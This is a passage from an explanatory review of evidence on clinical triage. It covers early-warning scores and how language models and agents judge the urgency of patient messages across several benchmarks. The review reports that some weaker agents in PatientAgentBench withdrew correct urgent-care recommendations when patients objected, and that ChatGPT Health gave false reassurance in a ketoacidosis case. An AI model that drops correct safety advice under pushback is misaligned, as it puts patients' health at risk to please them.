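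The threshold produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients, with a sensitivity of only 49%. If staff acted on every true alert, they would reach 49 of every 100 patients who deteriorate, slightly more than with the hypothetical 95% detector whose alerts they ignored half the time. They would also be interrupted far less, but the other 51 patients would get no alert.

Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the programme as 19 hospitals adopted it one after another. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which an alert reached the nurses with 28,462 in which the patient crossed the same threshold before the hospital had the system. Within 30 days, 15.8% of the first group had died, compared with 20.4% of the second. After adjustment for illness and for trends over time, the risk of death was 16%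 lower with the programme. Patients who never crossed the threshold did no worse, so the extra attention to others did not seem to harm them.

Randomisation decided the order of only the first three hospitals. Escobar and colleagues found no clear change in treatment or in how often staff measured vital signs, so they could not explain how the programme had saved lives, and they accept that a broader change in hospital culture might be responsible. Each hospital also had rapid-response nurses on duty around the clock with no patients of their own, which could help even without a score. They cite two earlier studies with less encouraging results. At one hospital system that automated NEWS, ward nurses largely ignored the alerts and mortality did not change. A randomised trial of a different alert shortened hospital stays but did not reduce deaths.

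A newer programme in New Jersey had a similar result with a weaker score. Eleven RWJBarnabas hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, which ranked patients less well than NEWS in Edelson and colleagues' comparison, to alert rapid-response teams automatically. Perry (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* that mortality among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The teams' workload grew, as the share of high-risk stays with a call to the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%*. The researchers credit staff training and the organised response along with the alerts, and a senior author says in Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* that the benefit "was not produced by an algorithm". The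 published figures compare patients before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed.

Wearable sensors, which can measure vital signs all day, have so far mostly added to the burden. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, such as interruptions and extra work, and 14 reported positive ones. In some hospitals staff ignored the alarms or switched them off.

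Some Dutch hospitals now have nurses filter the alerts from patients' homes. One nurse interviewed for *The organization of virtual care centers* (2026) estimated that about 20% are passed on to a specialist. This spares the specialists most of the alerts, but we can't tell from an interview whether the nurses were right not to pass on the other 80%.

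## How well do language models judge urgency from a message alone?

Language models sort messages accurately when doctors have written the messages for the test. In *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, Pham, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT-4 150 messages written by two kidney specialists, split equally between emergency, urgent and routine. The model chose the intended category for 93% of them, and every mistake was off by one level. But the specialists wrote each message to depict a clear situation, so the text had to show how urgent it was. Pham and colleagues warn that real messages are often more ambiguous.

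Basu and colleagues tested newer models on the 2,000 real Medicaid messages described earlier, 165 of which contained a hazard. They compared 13 tools, ranging from keyword rules to language models. Each tool had to decide immediately whether a single message contained a hazard, without seeing the patient's record or asking questions. The researchers instructed the language models to put safety first and to escalate when in doubt. The same tools also judged 41 cases scripted by physicians, 27 of them hazardous.

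| Model | Sensitivity, scripted cases | Sensitivity, real messages | Specificity, real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | 32.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.5% | 29.7% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 1.8% | 99.5% |

On the real messages, GPT-5.5 caught 53 hazards, missed 112 and raised 252 false alarms. Its PPV was 17%, about twice the share of hazards among all the messages, so a flag was only weak evidence of a hazard. Because the model answered only yes or no, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, or 0.59. By the same calculation, Claude's is 0.58 and Gemini's is 0.51. The best of the tools that gave a risk score, a statistical model trained on the network's own messages, reached 0.61.

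Basu and colleagues tried 217 voting schemes and 156 two-step combinations of the tools, but none reached their minimum of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The most balanced scheme, which flagged a message when at least three of the 13 tools did, had a sensitivity of 68.5% and a specificity of 57.5%.

The 80% minimum comes from a trial of a device that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs, and is a demanding standard for triage. The emergency nurses in Sax and colleagues' study had a sensitivity of 65.9%, on a different task and with the patient in front of them. Basu and colleagues did not test the medical assistants who usually read such messages first, so their study doesn't establish whether the tools are worse than current practice.

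### Is it worth screening messages before a clinician reads them?

Basu and colleagues also looked for settings in which software passes suspicious messages to a clinician and misses few hazards. They found two, one using a simple word-counting model set to flag messages readily and the other sending a message for review when at least two of the 13 tools flag it.

A clinic could also have a clinician read every message. The table below compares the three policies, counting a missed hazard as 25 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier fever example. Basu and colleagues built the same ratio into one of the tools they tested.

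| Policy, per 1,000 messages | Messages to review | False alarms | Hazards missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 918 | 0 | 918 |
| Word-counting model | 729 | 659 | 12 | 659 + 300 = 959 |
| Two or more tools flag | 878 | 801 | 5 | 801 + 125 = 926 |

By this measure, both settings are slightly worse than having no software, because the messages they leave unflagged are not safe enough to ignore. About 4.4% of the messages the word-counting model passes over contain a hazard, as do 4.1% of those the two-tool rule passes over, and both figures are above the 3.85% threshold from the fever example. At its current setting, the word-counting model is worthwhile only if the clinic considers a missed hazard less bad than about 22 false alarms. At a more cautious setting, it would send 913 messages for review and miss 2.5 hazards, for a total penalty of 895, about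 2% lower than reading everything.

The two-tool rule is also fairly simple in practice. Two of the 13 tools each flagged more than 90% of all messages, and that pair alone accounts for about 96% of the messages the rule sends for review. Basu and colleagues appear to have picked the word-counting model's threshold by trying every option on the 2,000 test messages, so the model would probably do a little worse on new ones.

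Several of the authors work for Waymark, a healthcare company, and the decision-support system in the comparison appears to be the company's own. One version of the system's main component, the controller, caught four of the 165 hazards, while the other flagged 91% of all messages. The article still recommends using the controller, or any other classifier tuned to be equally sensitive, as a first screen. The simple word-counting model, which produced the 729-message result, had a slightly higher AUROC than the controller (0.59 against 0.56).

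### Why did the models miss so many hazards?

Basu and colleagues mainly blame the way patients write. The real messages had a lower reading level than the scripted cases (US school grade 4.6 against 5.8), and 59% contained colloquialisms, compared with 20% of the scripted ones. They also cite abbreviations and unstated context, but by their own counts both were more common in the scripted cases. Abbreviations appeared in 36.6% of scripted cases and 24.5% of real messages, and references to something unstated appeared in 29.3% and 7.8%.

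That last measure counts phrases that refer to something outside the message, such as "it happened again," so it does not capture missing patient context. For example, a chemotherapy patient might write only "I have a fever and feel tired." The measure would not count this message, although it leaves out the most important fact, that the patient is on chemotherapy.

Colloquial language could still be part of the problem, but the scripted cases also differ from the real messages in other ways, since physicians chose the hazards and presumably made them recognisable. Testing the effect of wording properly would require rewriting the real messages in standard English, keeping the facts the same, and running the models on both versions, which Basu and colleagues did not do. Patients' language cannot be the main problem for Gemini, because it also missed 19 of the 27 scripted hazards.

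Showing the models examples did not help with real messages. In one version of the test, each language model also received eight similar messages from the network with the physicians' labels. The sensitivity of GPT-5.5 and Claude rose to 100% on the scripted cases but fell to 26.1% and 21.8%, respectively, on the real messages. The examples could show a model how the physicians labelled hazards, but they added no facts about the person who sent the new message.

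### Did the physicians have the patient's record?

Missing records can explain the models' errors only if the physicians who made the reference labels had more information than the models. Three physicians from the network labelled each message without seeing the tools' answers or one another's. The article does not report whether they could open the patient's chart. The team linked the finished test set to patients' records to describe the patients, and the messages were not connected to the conversations they came from. Both details suggest, but do not prove, that the physicians judged the text alone.

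If so, the physicians' agreement is revealing. Their Fleiss' kappa for whether a message contained a hazard was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With hazards in 8.25% of messages, the chance that a second physician would flag a message that the first had flagged is

0.0825 + 0.82 × (1 − 0.0825) = 0.83

If the first physician leaves a message unflagged, the chance that the second would too is 0.9175 + 0.82 × 0.0825, or about 0.99. One physician judged against another's labels would therefore have a sensitivity of about 83% and a specificity of about 99%, which is enough to pass the test that every tool failed.

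On this reading, the messages contained signs of urgency that physicians could detect and the tools mostly missed. The physicians had the same messages, so the limit on what a message can reveal would not explain the gap. Better models or better instructions could then raise the scores substantially.

If the physicians did have the chart, the tools were tested against judgements based partly on facts missing from the message. Those facts could have mattered, since these patients averaged four emergency visits a year, about four times the national rate for adults on Medicaid. Some of the hazards the tools missed might then be impossible to recognise from the message.

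The physicians may also have agreed so well because they followed the same rules. They worked for the same network and chose from a fixed list of hazard categories. A hazard did not have to be an emergency, and the physicians separately recorded the action each message called for, on an eight-step scale from self-care to emergency services. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a related study by many of the same researchers, included privacy concerns and problems with taking prescribed medicine among its scripted hazards. A model that looks for emergencies could reasonably leave such messages unflagged.

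The related study seems at first to show directly that a model can find hazards in the text. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged 45% of 144 hazardous cases. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a message, and it separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98. They concluded that the model encodes nearly all the information it needs but does not use it in its answers.

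The mix of cases weakens that conclusion. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were scripted, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that detected only whether a case was scripted would have an AUROC of 0.83. With only 12 real hazards, the result is weak evidence of whether the model recognises danger in real patient messages.

### What happens when the labels come from the same words?

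Suppose physicians label the message "I have a fever and feel tired" without seeing the patient's record, and decide that it can wait. In the earlier example, 39 of the 1,000 people who send it need urgent care. Software that flags nobody would get a perfect score while missing all 39. Software that checked the records and flagged the 50 chemotherapy patients would find 20 of the 39, but the test would count all 50 flags as false alarms.

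A test of this kind measures whether software interprets a message as a physician would. This matters because a tool that misreads "crushing chest pain" is dangerous no matter what else it can look up. But the test cannot measure how many patients are in danger for reasons that neither the software nor the physician could see.

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a large test of how well language models judge urgency, contains 914 cases from online posts, chatbot conversations, patient messages and written case descriptions. Twenty emergency physicians labelled 667 of the cases from the text alone. Five of them rated each of these cases on a four-level scale from staying at home to going to an emergency department now. They disagreed substantially on 217, about a third of the cases they rated. Some of that disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about what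 the text leaves out, such as whether the person is otherwise healthy or may have a serious illness.

In *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), asking for more information is a correct answer for 286 of the 1,059 test items, so models don't have to guess. In one of these, a user writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" Even when instructed to be brief, safe and practical, the 11 models did nothing but ask for more information in only 33.5% of such cases. They often recommended care before they knew enough to choose it. One weakness of these labels is that GPT-5.5 both drafted the cases and classified the models' answers. A doctoral student in public health checked cases that the software had marked as doubtful, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement.

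Patients' later outcomes would be a more independent check. Basu and colleagues linked all 2,000 messages to patient records, and nearly all of the patients had data on emergency visits and hospital admissions. They could have counted how many people with a supposedly harmless message went to an emergency department within a few days, but the article does not report this. The count would need to be compared with ordinary weeks, because if 1,000 of these patients averaged four emergency visits a year, they would make about 77 visits in a typical week whether or not they had sent a message.

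### The same model can err in either direction

Claude Opus 4.7 found 30% of the hazards in the Medicaid messages but chose the right urgency level for 85.3% of the 527 clear cases in AcuityBench. Half of those clear cases were emergencies, and the set excluded cases on which the physicians disagreed. The two tests also involved different tasks. A clinic that relied on either figure alone would badly misjudge how the model would handle the clinic's messages.

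The form of the answer matters too. Linzmayer and colleagues first asked each model to pick one of the four levels, then to reply in its own words, as a chatbot would. They used another model to judge how urgent the reply made the problem sound.

| Model | Under-triage, picking a level | Under-triage, own words | Over-triage, picking a level | Over-triage, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.6% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
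| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 6.8% |

All 12 models under-triaged more and over-triaged less when they answered in their own words than when they answered multiple-choice questions. The model that judged the replies may account for some of this difference, since readers can interpret the urgency of a conversational reply differently. Its ratings matched those of two human readers 75% to 84% of the time, though the readers matched each other only 73% of the time. A model that passes a multiple-choice test may still give patients advice that sounds less urgent than it should.

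When language models worked from notes of phone calls, their main error was over-triage, the opposite of the main error in the Medicaid study. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) gave models the brief notes that a telephone triage nurse works from. When asked directly how urgent each case was, the models over-triaged up to 44% of cases. The researchers then had the models work through telephone nurses' written guidelines one question at a time. On a subset of the cases, this cut over-triage from as much as 50% to at most 2%, and under-triage stayed low. The work comes mainly from Vstorm, the company that developed the system.

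These results make it hard to blame the Medicaid failures on the models alone. Basu and colleagues used one basic prompt for the language models and did not compare it with a plainer one. They could adjust the threshold of the six tools that gave a risk score, but no threshold brought any of those tools to 80% on both measures. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini gave only yes-or-no answers. With a prompt that made it flag more messages, GPT-5.5 would probably have caught more hazards and raised more false alarms, but nobody can tell from this study how many more of each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, which might do better.

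### Can software put an inbox in the right order?

A clinic that intends to read every message could use software to decide which ones to read first. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, tested models on this task by showing them two messages and asking which patient needed attention sooner. Software can sort a whole inbox by comparing every pair, which takes 435 comparisons for 30 messages. A mistake then delays a reply rather than preventing one, but the delay could still harm someone with an emergency, because clinics may take two or three days to get through their messages.

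Gatto and colleagues labeled 388 real messages to an American hospital by having a language model read the clinician's reply to each one and assign one of six levels, from needing emergency care to needing no attention. Clinicians at a hospital can usually consult the chart before they reply, so these labels may reflect facts that the patient left out. They may also reflect factors such as whether the clinic had a free appointment that week.

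The models received each message along with a summary of the patient's diagnoses, medicines and current problems. The table shows how often they picked the more urgent of two real messages. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Four or five levels apart | Two or three levels apart | One level apart | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 76% | 58% | 70% |
| MedGemma-27B | 80% | 74% | 60% | 68% |
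| MedGemma-27B, trained on this task | 92% | 78% | 72% | 77% |

The models could usually tell an emergency from a stuffy nose. They were much worse at telling a patient who should be seen today from one who could wait a day or two, a choice that a busy clinic faces more often. Ordinary pairs of messages would probably be harder to rank than the ones tested, because the researchers kept only pairs in which the clinicians' replies made clear which message was more urgent. The researchers could not test the large commercial models because patient data had to stay on the hospital's secure server, so stronger models might do better.

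An anxious tone can make a message seem more urgent than it is. Gatto and colleagues instructed the models to go by the medical facts and ignore the tone, but did not test whether the models followed that instruction. Researchers could test this by giving the models calm and frightened versions of the same message and comparing the answers.

Reply-based labels can also hide disagreement among clinicians. The benchmark includes 362 test posts from an online forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions. Gatto and colleagues gave each post a single urgency level based on the replies. AcuityBench reuses these posts, and its emergency physicians disagreed substantially about 133 of them.

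For one part of the benchmark, triage nurses and physicians compared 30 invented messages, each paired with a real patient's record. They could see the records and said these often helped break ties between similar messages. Removing the records from the models' input made little difference overall. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 70%, while that of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 59% to 62%. On the closest pairs, where the nurses and physicians had found the records most useful, three of the four models did better with them, by three to six percentage points. All of these comparisons involve the same 30 messages, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

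## Do test results or follow-up questions fix the errors?

When a patient's message leaves out something important, software might get it from measurements, such as a pulse or a blood test, or by asking the patient. A January 2026 experiment on a consumer chatbot tested how much measurements help.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing ChatGPT Health, the part of ChatGPT for health questions, two days after OpenAI launched it on January 7. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes 30 medical scenarios, each written in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. The researchers then made 16 variants of each of these 60 cases by changing the patient's race and sex, and by including or leaving out a practical obstacle to getting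 care and a relative's remark that played down the symptoms. This produced 960 answers.

Each prompt told the chatbot to pick one of four levels, from staying at home to going to an emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct levels with the help of published guidelines. For half the scenarios, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other 15 had one correct level, and the table shows how often ChatGPT Health chose it.

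| Correct level | Scenarios | Symptoms and history only | With test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 4.7% | 65.6% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 89.1% | 96.9% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 67.5% | 86.2% |
| Emergency department now | 2 | 53.1% | 43.8% |
| All | 15 | 54.6% | 77.9% |

Test results helped a great deal overall. The study gives an odds ratio of 9.4 for a correct answer, comparing the same scenario with and without test results. When all scenarios were pooled, the odds of a correct answer rose about threefold.

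Most of the gain came from minor problems. Without results, ChatGPT Health told nearly every patient with a harmless condition to see a doctor. Some of that caution was reasonable. For example, one of the harmless conditions was blood in the urine after exercise, and a careful doctor without test results might also want to see that patient. The study counted this caution as over-triage because it used the same correct level for a scenario with and without results.

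In emergencies, accuracy was lower with test results than without them, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). It also combines two scenarios, and accuracy rose with the results in one and fell in the other.

### Normal readings in an emergency

The two emergencies in the main test were a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. After a reviewer questioned the small number, the researchers added four textbook emergencies.

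| Scenario | Under-triaged without results | Under-triaged with results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The study's most quoted figure, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, comes from only the first two rows. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors behind that figure, and test results made errors on asthma slightly less likely. Test results made errors more likely only in ketoacidosis.

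The ketoacidosis patient was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who was thirsty, mildly nauseated and passing a lot of urine. The blood tests met the diagnostic criteria for ketoacidosis, which needs emergency treatment even when it is mild. But the patient was alert and had normal oxygen, potassium and kidney function. Ramaswamy and colleagues reproduce five answers that recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and all five mention some of these normal findings. One reads, "Your potassium and creatinine are currently okay, which is reassuring". At least one of the five named the condition correctly.

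This is false reassurance, in which a normal reading lowers concern about an illness that would not have disturbed it. A normal reading is evidence against an illness only to the extent that it is rarer in people who have the illness. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of ketoacidosis, and oxygen is normal in 95% of people with the condition and 97% of similar people without it. After a normal oxygen reading, the chance is

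(0.40 × 0.95) / (0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.97) = 39.5%

A normal reading that is irrelevant to the patient's condition gives the doctor almost no information. A triage system that treats every normal value as slight evidence that the patient is well will make errors, and those errors will grow as it receives more irrelevant values.

Early-warning scores have a similar weakness. If blood pressure and temperature were normal, NEWS2 would give this patient 1 point, for a pulse of 104. The asthma patient would score 4 or 5, around the threshold for an urgent review.

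In the asthma case, one of the most worrying results was a carbon dioxide level of 46 mmHg, just above the usual range. Someone who is breathing fast normally clears extra carbon dioxide, so a level that is not low can mean the patient is tiring. The patient's peak flow, a measure of how fast a person can breathe out, was 62% of their personal best. ChatGPT Health's answers instead gave weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences and breathe without straining the neck muscles. Trouble speaking and straining those muscles tend to appear late, when the patient is already close to respiratory failure.

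The 32 ketoacidosis runs were near-copies of a single case, so their 5-to-0 split is weaker evidence than it would be from independent runs, where it would arise by chance about 4% of the time. One of the journal's reviewers made the same point about the whole study, arguing that the count of 960 answers overstates the amount of testing when the variations hardly change the output.

Another of the study's findings shows that a result from one scenario can mislead. Normal laboratory results do not seem to stop ChatGPT Health from displaying a crisis-line banner, though they appeared to in a case of suicidal thoughts with a method in mind. In that case, the banner appeared in all 16 runs without results and in none of the 16 with normal ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested seven such scenarios. In one, the pattern reversed, with a banner in all 16 runs with results and in 7 of 16 without.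 Across all seven, the banner appeared in 18 of 112 runs with results and 23 of 112 without. Displaying a crisis banner this erratically is a serious fault. The ketoacidosis result has not been checked on other cases in the same way.

A simpler explanation for many of the errors is that ChatGPT Health favoured the middle of the triage scale. It would then over-triage minor problems and under-triage emergencies even if it didn't misread any particular results. This explanation fits the asthma errors, which were common in both versions, better than the ketoacidosis errors, which appeared only when the results were included.

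### When a relative says it is nothing

In half of the variants, the message included a remark from family or friends that downplayed the symptoms. In the borderline scenarios, where two triage levels were acceptable, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual answer in 13.3% of runs with the remark and 3.3% of runs without it (odds ratio 11.7).

The effect on safety was smaller than that ratio suggests. Of the 40 changed answers, 21 became less urgent and 19 became more urgent, so the answers did not consistently shift in the direction of the remark. Nearly all the borderline answers stayed at or above the lowest level of urgency the physicians considered safe. In the urgent scenarios with one correct answer, under-triage was less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), though the difference could be due to chance.

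The relative's remark had a far larger effect on another model. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, ran the study's asthma and ketoacidosis prompts, in the versions without test results, on two other models. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in 13 of 16 runs without the relative's remark and in only 3 of 16 with it. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 of its runs. A remark like this adds hardly any information about the patient, and a model that gives it much weight can triage less accurately than if the patient had written less.

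### Was the multiple-choice format to blame?

Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their paper as a rebuttal, arguing that the original prompts resembled an exam more than a conversation. The chatbot had to give a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro's team tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios of its own, including versions of the two main emergencies.

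They ran an asthma case 25 times on each model, with and without the demand for a letter.

| Emergency care recommended | Forced to pick a letter | In its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

For three of the five models, the result depended on the format. Across all 17 scenarios, the benefit of using ordinary messages and free replies was much smaller, with accuracy of 70.1% compared with 63.6% in the exam format.

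The paper's own data do not support its title as a general claim. The researchers also took the original study's prompts for asthma and ketoacidosis and removed the exam format in stages. With the format intact, the five models recommended emergency care in 6 of 10 answers. When only the case and the patient's question remained, they clearly did so in 4 of 20, and when only the case remained, in 1 of 20. (In another three answers, the two models that served as judges disagreed.) On these prompts, the exam format made the advice more urgent. Linzmayer and colleagues found the same with all 12 models in AcuityBench. The format clearly matters, but nobody can predict from these studies whether it will make a given model's advice on a given case more or less urgent.

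The rebuttal also does not settle the question of false reassurance. It reports that all five models recognised ketoacidosis as an emergency every time, and suggests that ChatGPT Health's errors came from the product rather than the underlying model. But its scenario combined ketoacidosis with acute kidney injury, whereas the original patient had normal kidney function. When the rebuttal used the original ketoacidosis prompt, it used the version without test results, which ChatGPT Health had triaged correctly in all 16 runs. It did not test the version that ChatGPT Health got wrong. It also could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia at the time.

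One of their less prominent results supports the idea that extra detail can do harm. They wrote the asthma case in three ways and made the models answer with a letter each time. The models recommended emergency care in 10 of 25 runs with the full structured description, 12 of 25 with a realistic patient message, and 25 of 25 with a very short one. Perhaps the short message left out the details that made the attack sound manageable. Across all 17 scenarios, the models were correct slightly less often with the short messages (61.2%) than with the structured descriptions (68.0%). As with ChatGPT Health, more information seemed to help on average but hurt in one of the emergencies.

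The ban on questions seems to have had little effect by itself. When the researchers added only that instruction to a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 stayed at 5 correct answers out of 10, Gemini 3 Flash went from 6 to 7, and both Claude models stayed at 10. But every test was one message and one reply. A model that asked a question would not have received an answer, so the experiment could not measure how much asking questions would help.

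### What a question can recover

The earlier example of 1,000 identical fever messages gives a rough idea of how much a follow-up question could help. Suppose the software asks everyone, "Are you having treatment for cancer?" and 90% of the 50 chemotherapy patients say yes. It flags those 45 people, of whom 18 are urgent and 27 are false alarms. It misses the other two urgent chemotherapy patients and the 19 urgent patients who are not having chemotherapy. If each missed urgent patient counts as much as 25 false alarms, the error total is 27 + 25 × 21 = 552, compared with 961 for flagging everyone and 505 for software that can look up chemotherapy in the record. Compared with flagging everyone, the question reduces the total by about 90% as much as the record lookup does.

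The software has to ask the right question, though, and the patient has to know the answer, and neither is certain. More than half of the conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely in their trial with members of the public began with incomplete information, so the outcome depended heavily on the rest of the conversation.

Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, measured how much language models learn by asking questions. They built simulated patients from the records of 4,041 real emergency visits. One language model played the triage nurse and could see the patient's age, vital signs and some earlier diagnoses. Another played the patient, who knew the symptoms, medical history and medicines but did not volunteer everything. The nurse model had ten rounds to ask questions.

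After two rounds, all 11 models the researchers tested had drawn out about 19% of what the patient could report, and after six rounds about 53%. By the tenth round, the totals ranged from 58% to 68%, with GPT-5.6 at 66% and Claude Fable 5 at 64%. For medical history and medicines, the facts most likely to reveal something like chemotherapy, the range was only 43% to 57%. Not every missing fact matters. In the researchers' own sample conversations, ten rounds brought out 66% of all facts but 86% of those they had marked as important for triage. The simulated patients had an accurate list of their medicines to draw on, so real patients may do worse.

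Collecting information and using it for triage appear to be separate skills, so a test of one is a poor measure of the other. In another test, Zhu and colleagues gave every model the same completed conversations and asked for an ESI level. GPT-5.6 rated 37% of the patients as less urgent than the level in the hospital's records, and Claude Fable 5 did so for 41%. GLM-4.7-Flash, the open model that had collected the most facts, under-rated the urgency of 62%.

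Those under-triage rates are probably too high. They were measured against the triage nurse's rating, and the nurses in Sax and colleagues' study over-triaged far more often than they under-triaged. If the nurses in these records were similarly cautious, some of the models' lower ratings were right. But the nurses had also seen the patients, and a written conversation does not show that someone is grey and sweating. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the ratings with what happened to the patients later, which would have helped to show whether the lower ratings were right.

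If a model could detect when it lacked information, it could pass the case to a person, but the evidence that models can do this is mixed. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and within a given scenario its confidence did not predict whether it was right. In Zhu and colleagues' test, most models were at least as confident when they made a severe under-triage error as when they were correct. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made such errors, which a clinic would need to use confidence to pick out cases for review.

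### Agents that act before they ask

Some triage agents can also book appointments and order repeat prescriptions. This creates a new kind of under-triage, because an agent can complete a task correctly without assessing whether the patient is ill. Someone who asks for more blood pressure tablets may have been fainting since the dose went up, and a refill request gives them no particular reason to mention it.

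*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in this role. Each model held 1,200 conversations with simulated patients and had 15 tools for appointments, prescriptions, video calls and patient details. It could see the patient's medicines and personal details but had to ask about current symptoms. Two language models scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six measures, and 3 or more counted as a pass.

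Almost every agent did what the patient asked, with pass rates of 93% to 100% for completing the task. Triage varied far more.

| Model | Triage pass rate | Average triage score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 3.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 3.45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 3.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 3.03 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 2.80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 2.78 |
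| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 2.66 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 32% | 2.56 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 2.55 |

The agents reliably escalated obvious emergencies. Their most common fault was recommending a level of care or carrying out a request before asking enough questions. They often handled refills and other administrative requests without asking any clinical questions, even for patients on complicated combinations of medicines. Some of the weakest agents correctly recommended urgent care, then withdrew the recommendation when the patient objected.

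Triage scores were lowest with patients who were terse, stoic or sceptical. These patients leave the most out of their messages, so good questions matter most for them. GPT-5.5 had the widest gap of any model, with a difference of 0.79 points between its average scores for the easiest and hardest personality types.

Changing the agent's instructions improved triage more than changing the model did. Vatanparvar and colleagues redesigned the agent to ask targeted clinical questions before acting whenever the patient's profile was complex, even if the request was administrative. Claude Opus 4.8's average triage score rose from 3.70 to 4.36, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 3.77 to 4.30. The two models had scored nearly the same before the redesign. The extra questions slightly lowered both agents' scores for completing the patient's task.

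That improvement is partly built into the scoring, because the triage score depends in part on whether the agent asked targeted questions before acting. An agent designed to ask them will score higher whether or not the answers change anything. The benchmark does not measure how many dangerous cases the questions uncovered, or how many patients would abandon a refill request after three questions about their health. The authors work for Amazon, the patients were simulated, and the two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also among the models tested. Clinicians who scored a sample of the conversations were within one point of the judges on triage 84% of the time, and the judges tended to be stricter.

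### When measurements are missing

In an emergency department, software may have to rank a patient before anyone has taken their blood pressure or examined them. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) tested the effect of missing information by deleting parts of children's emergency records. The triage level chosen by a small model trained on the hospital's own decisions differed from the recorded level in 25.9% of cases with nothing deleted, 29.0% without the examination, and 29.8% without the vital signs.

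Losses of three or four percentage points seem mild. The description of the problem may contain most of what matters, or the model may have learned the levels this hospital's nurses usually give for each complaint and could apply them without measurements. The study's results don't show which explanation is correct, because the model was scored against the nurses' own decisions.

GPT-4o, an older general model, disagreed with the nurses less often after the researchers deleted information, with the rate falling from 57.0% to 48.4%. But it under-triaged more without the examination. A hospital that looked only at overall agreement could conclude that the model works better with less information about the child.

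These tests probably also understate the problem, because the researchers started from fairly complete records and removed the same item from each one. In practice, whether a measurement is taken can depend on the patient's condition. A nurse may skip the blood pressure of a child who is running around the waiting room, or of one who was rushed straight to a resuscitation bay. A model can behave quite differently when gaps have a pattern, as in Groenwold's simulation.

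Direct tests of how models handle real gaps in patient records are hard to find. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, deliberately included patients with incomplete records in their sample of 1,000 from an American hospital, and they conclude that language models cope well with missing data. But they report only overall scores, so readers cannot see how the models did on the incomplete records. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of language software in emergency departments, finds that other evaluations typically use notes that already contain information gathered later in the visit. Such tests can make a model look ready for triage when it has only been tested on notes that include information unavailable at triage.

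A model that is accurate on average with incomplete records can still mislead staff about an individual patient. *CRS-Triage* (2026) points out that existing methods fill in or mark missing values but do not measure how well the remaining data supports a particular prediction. A nurse who receives a "level III" from such a system cannot tell whether the system had a full set of vital signs or only an age and a complaint.

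## Does access to the patient's record make triage safer?

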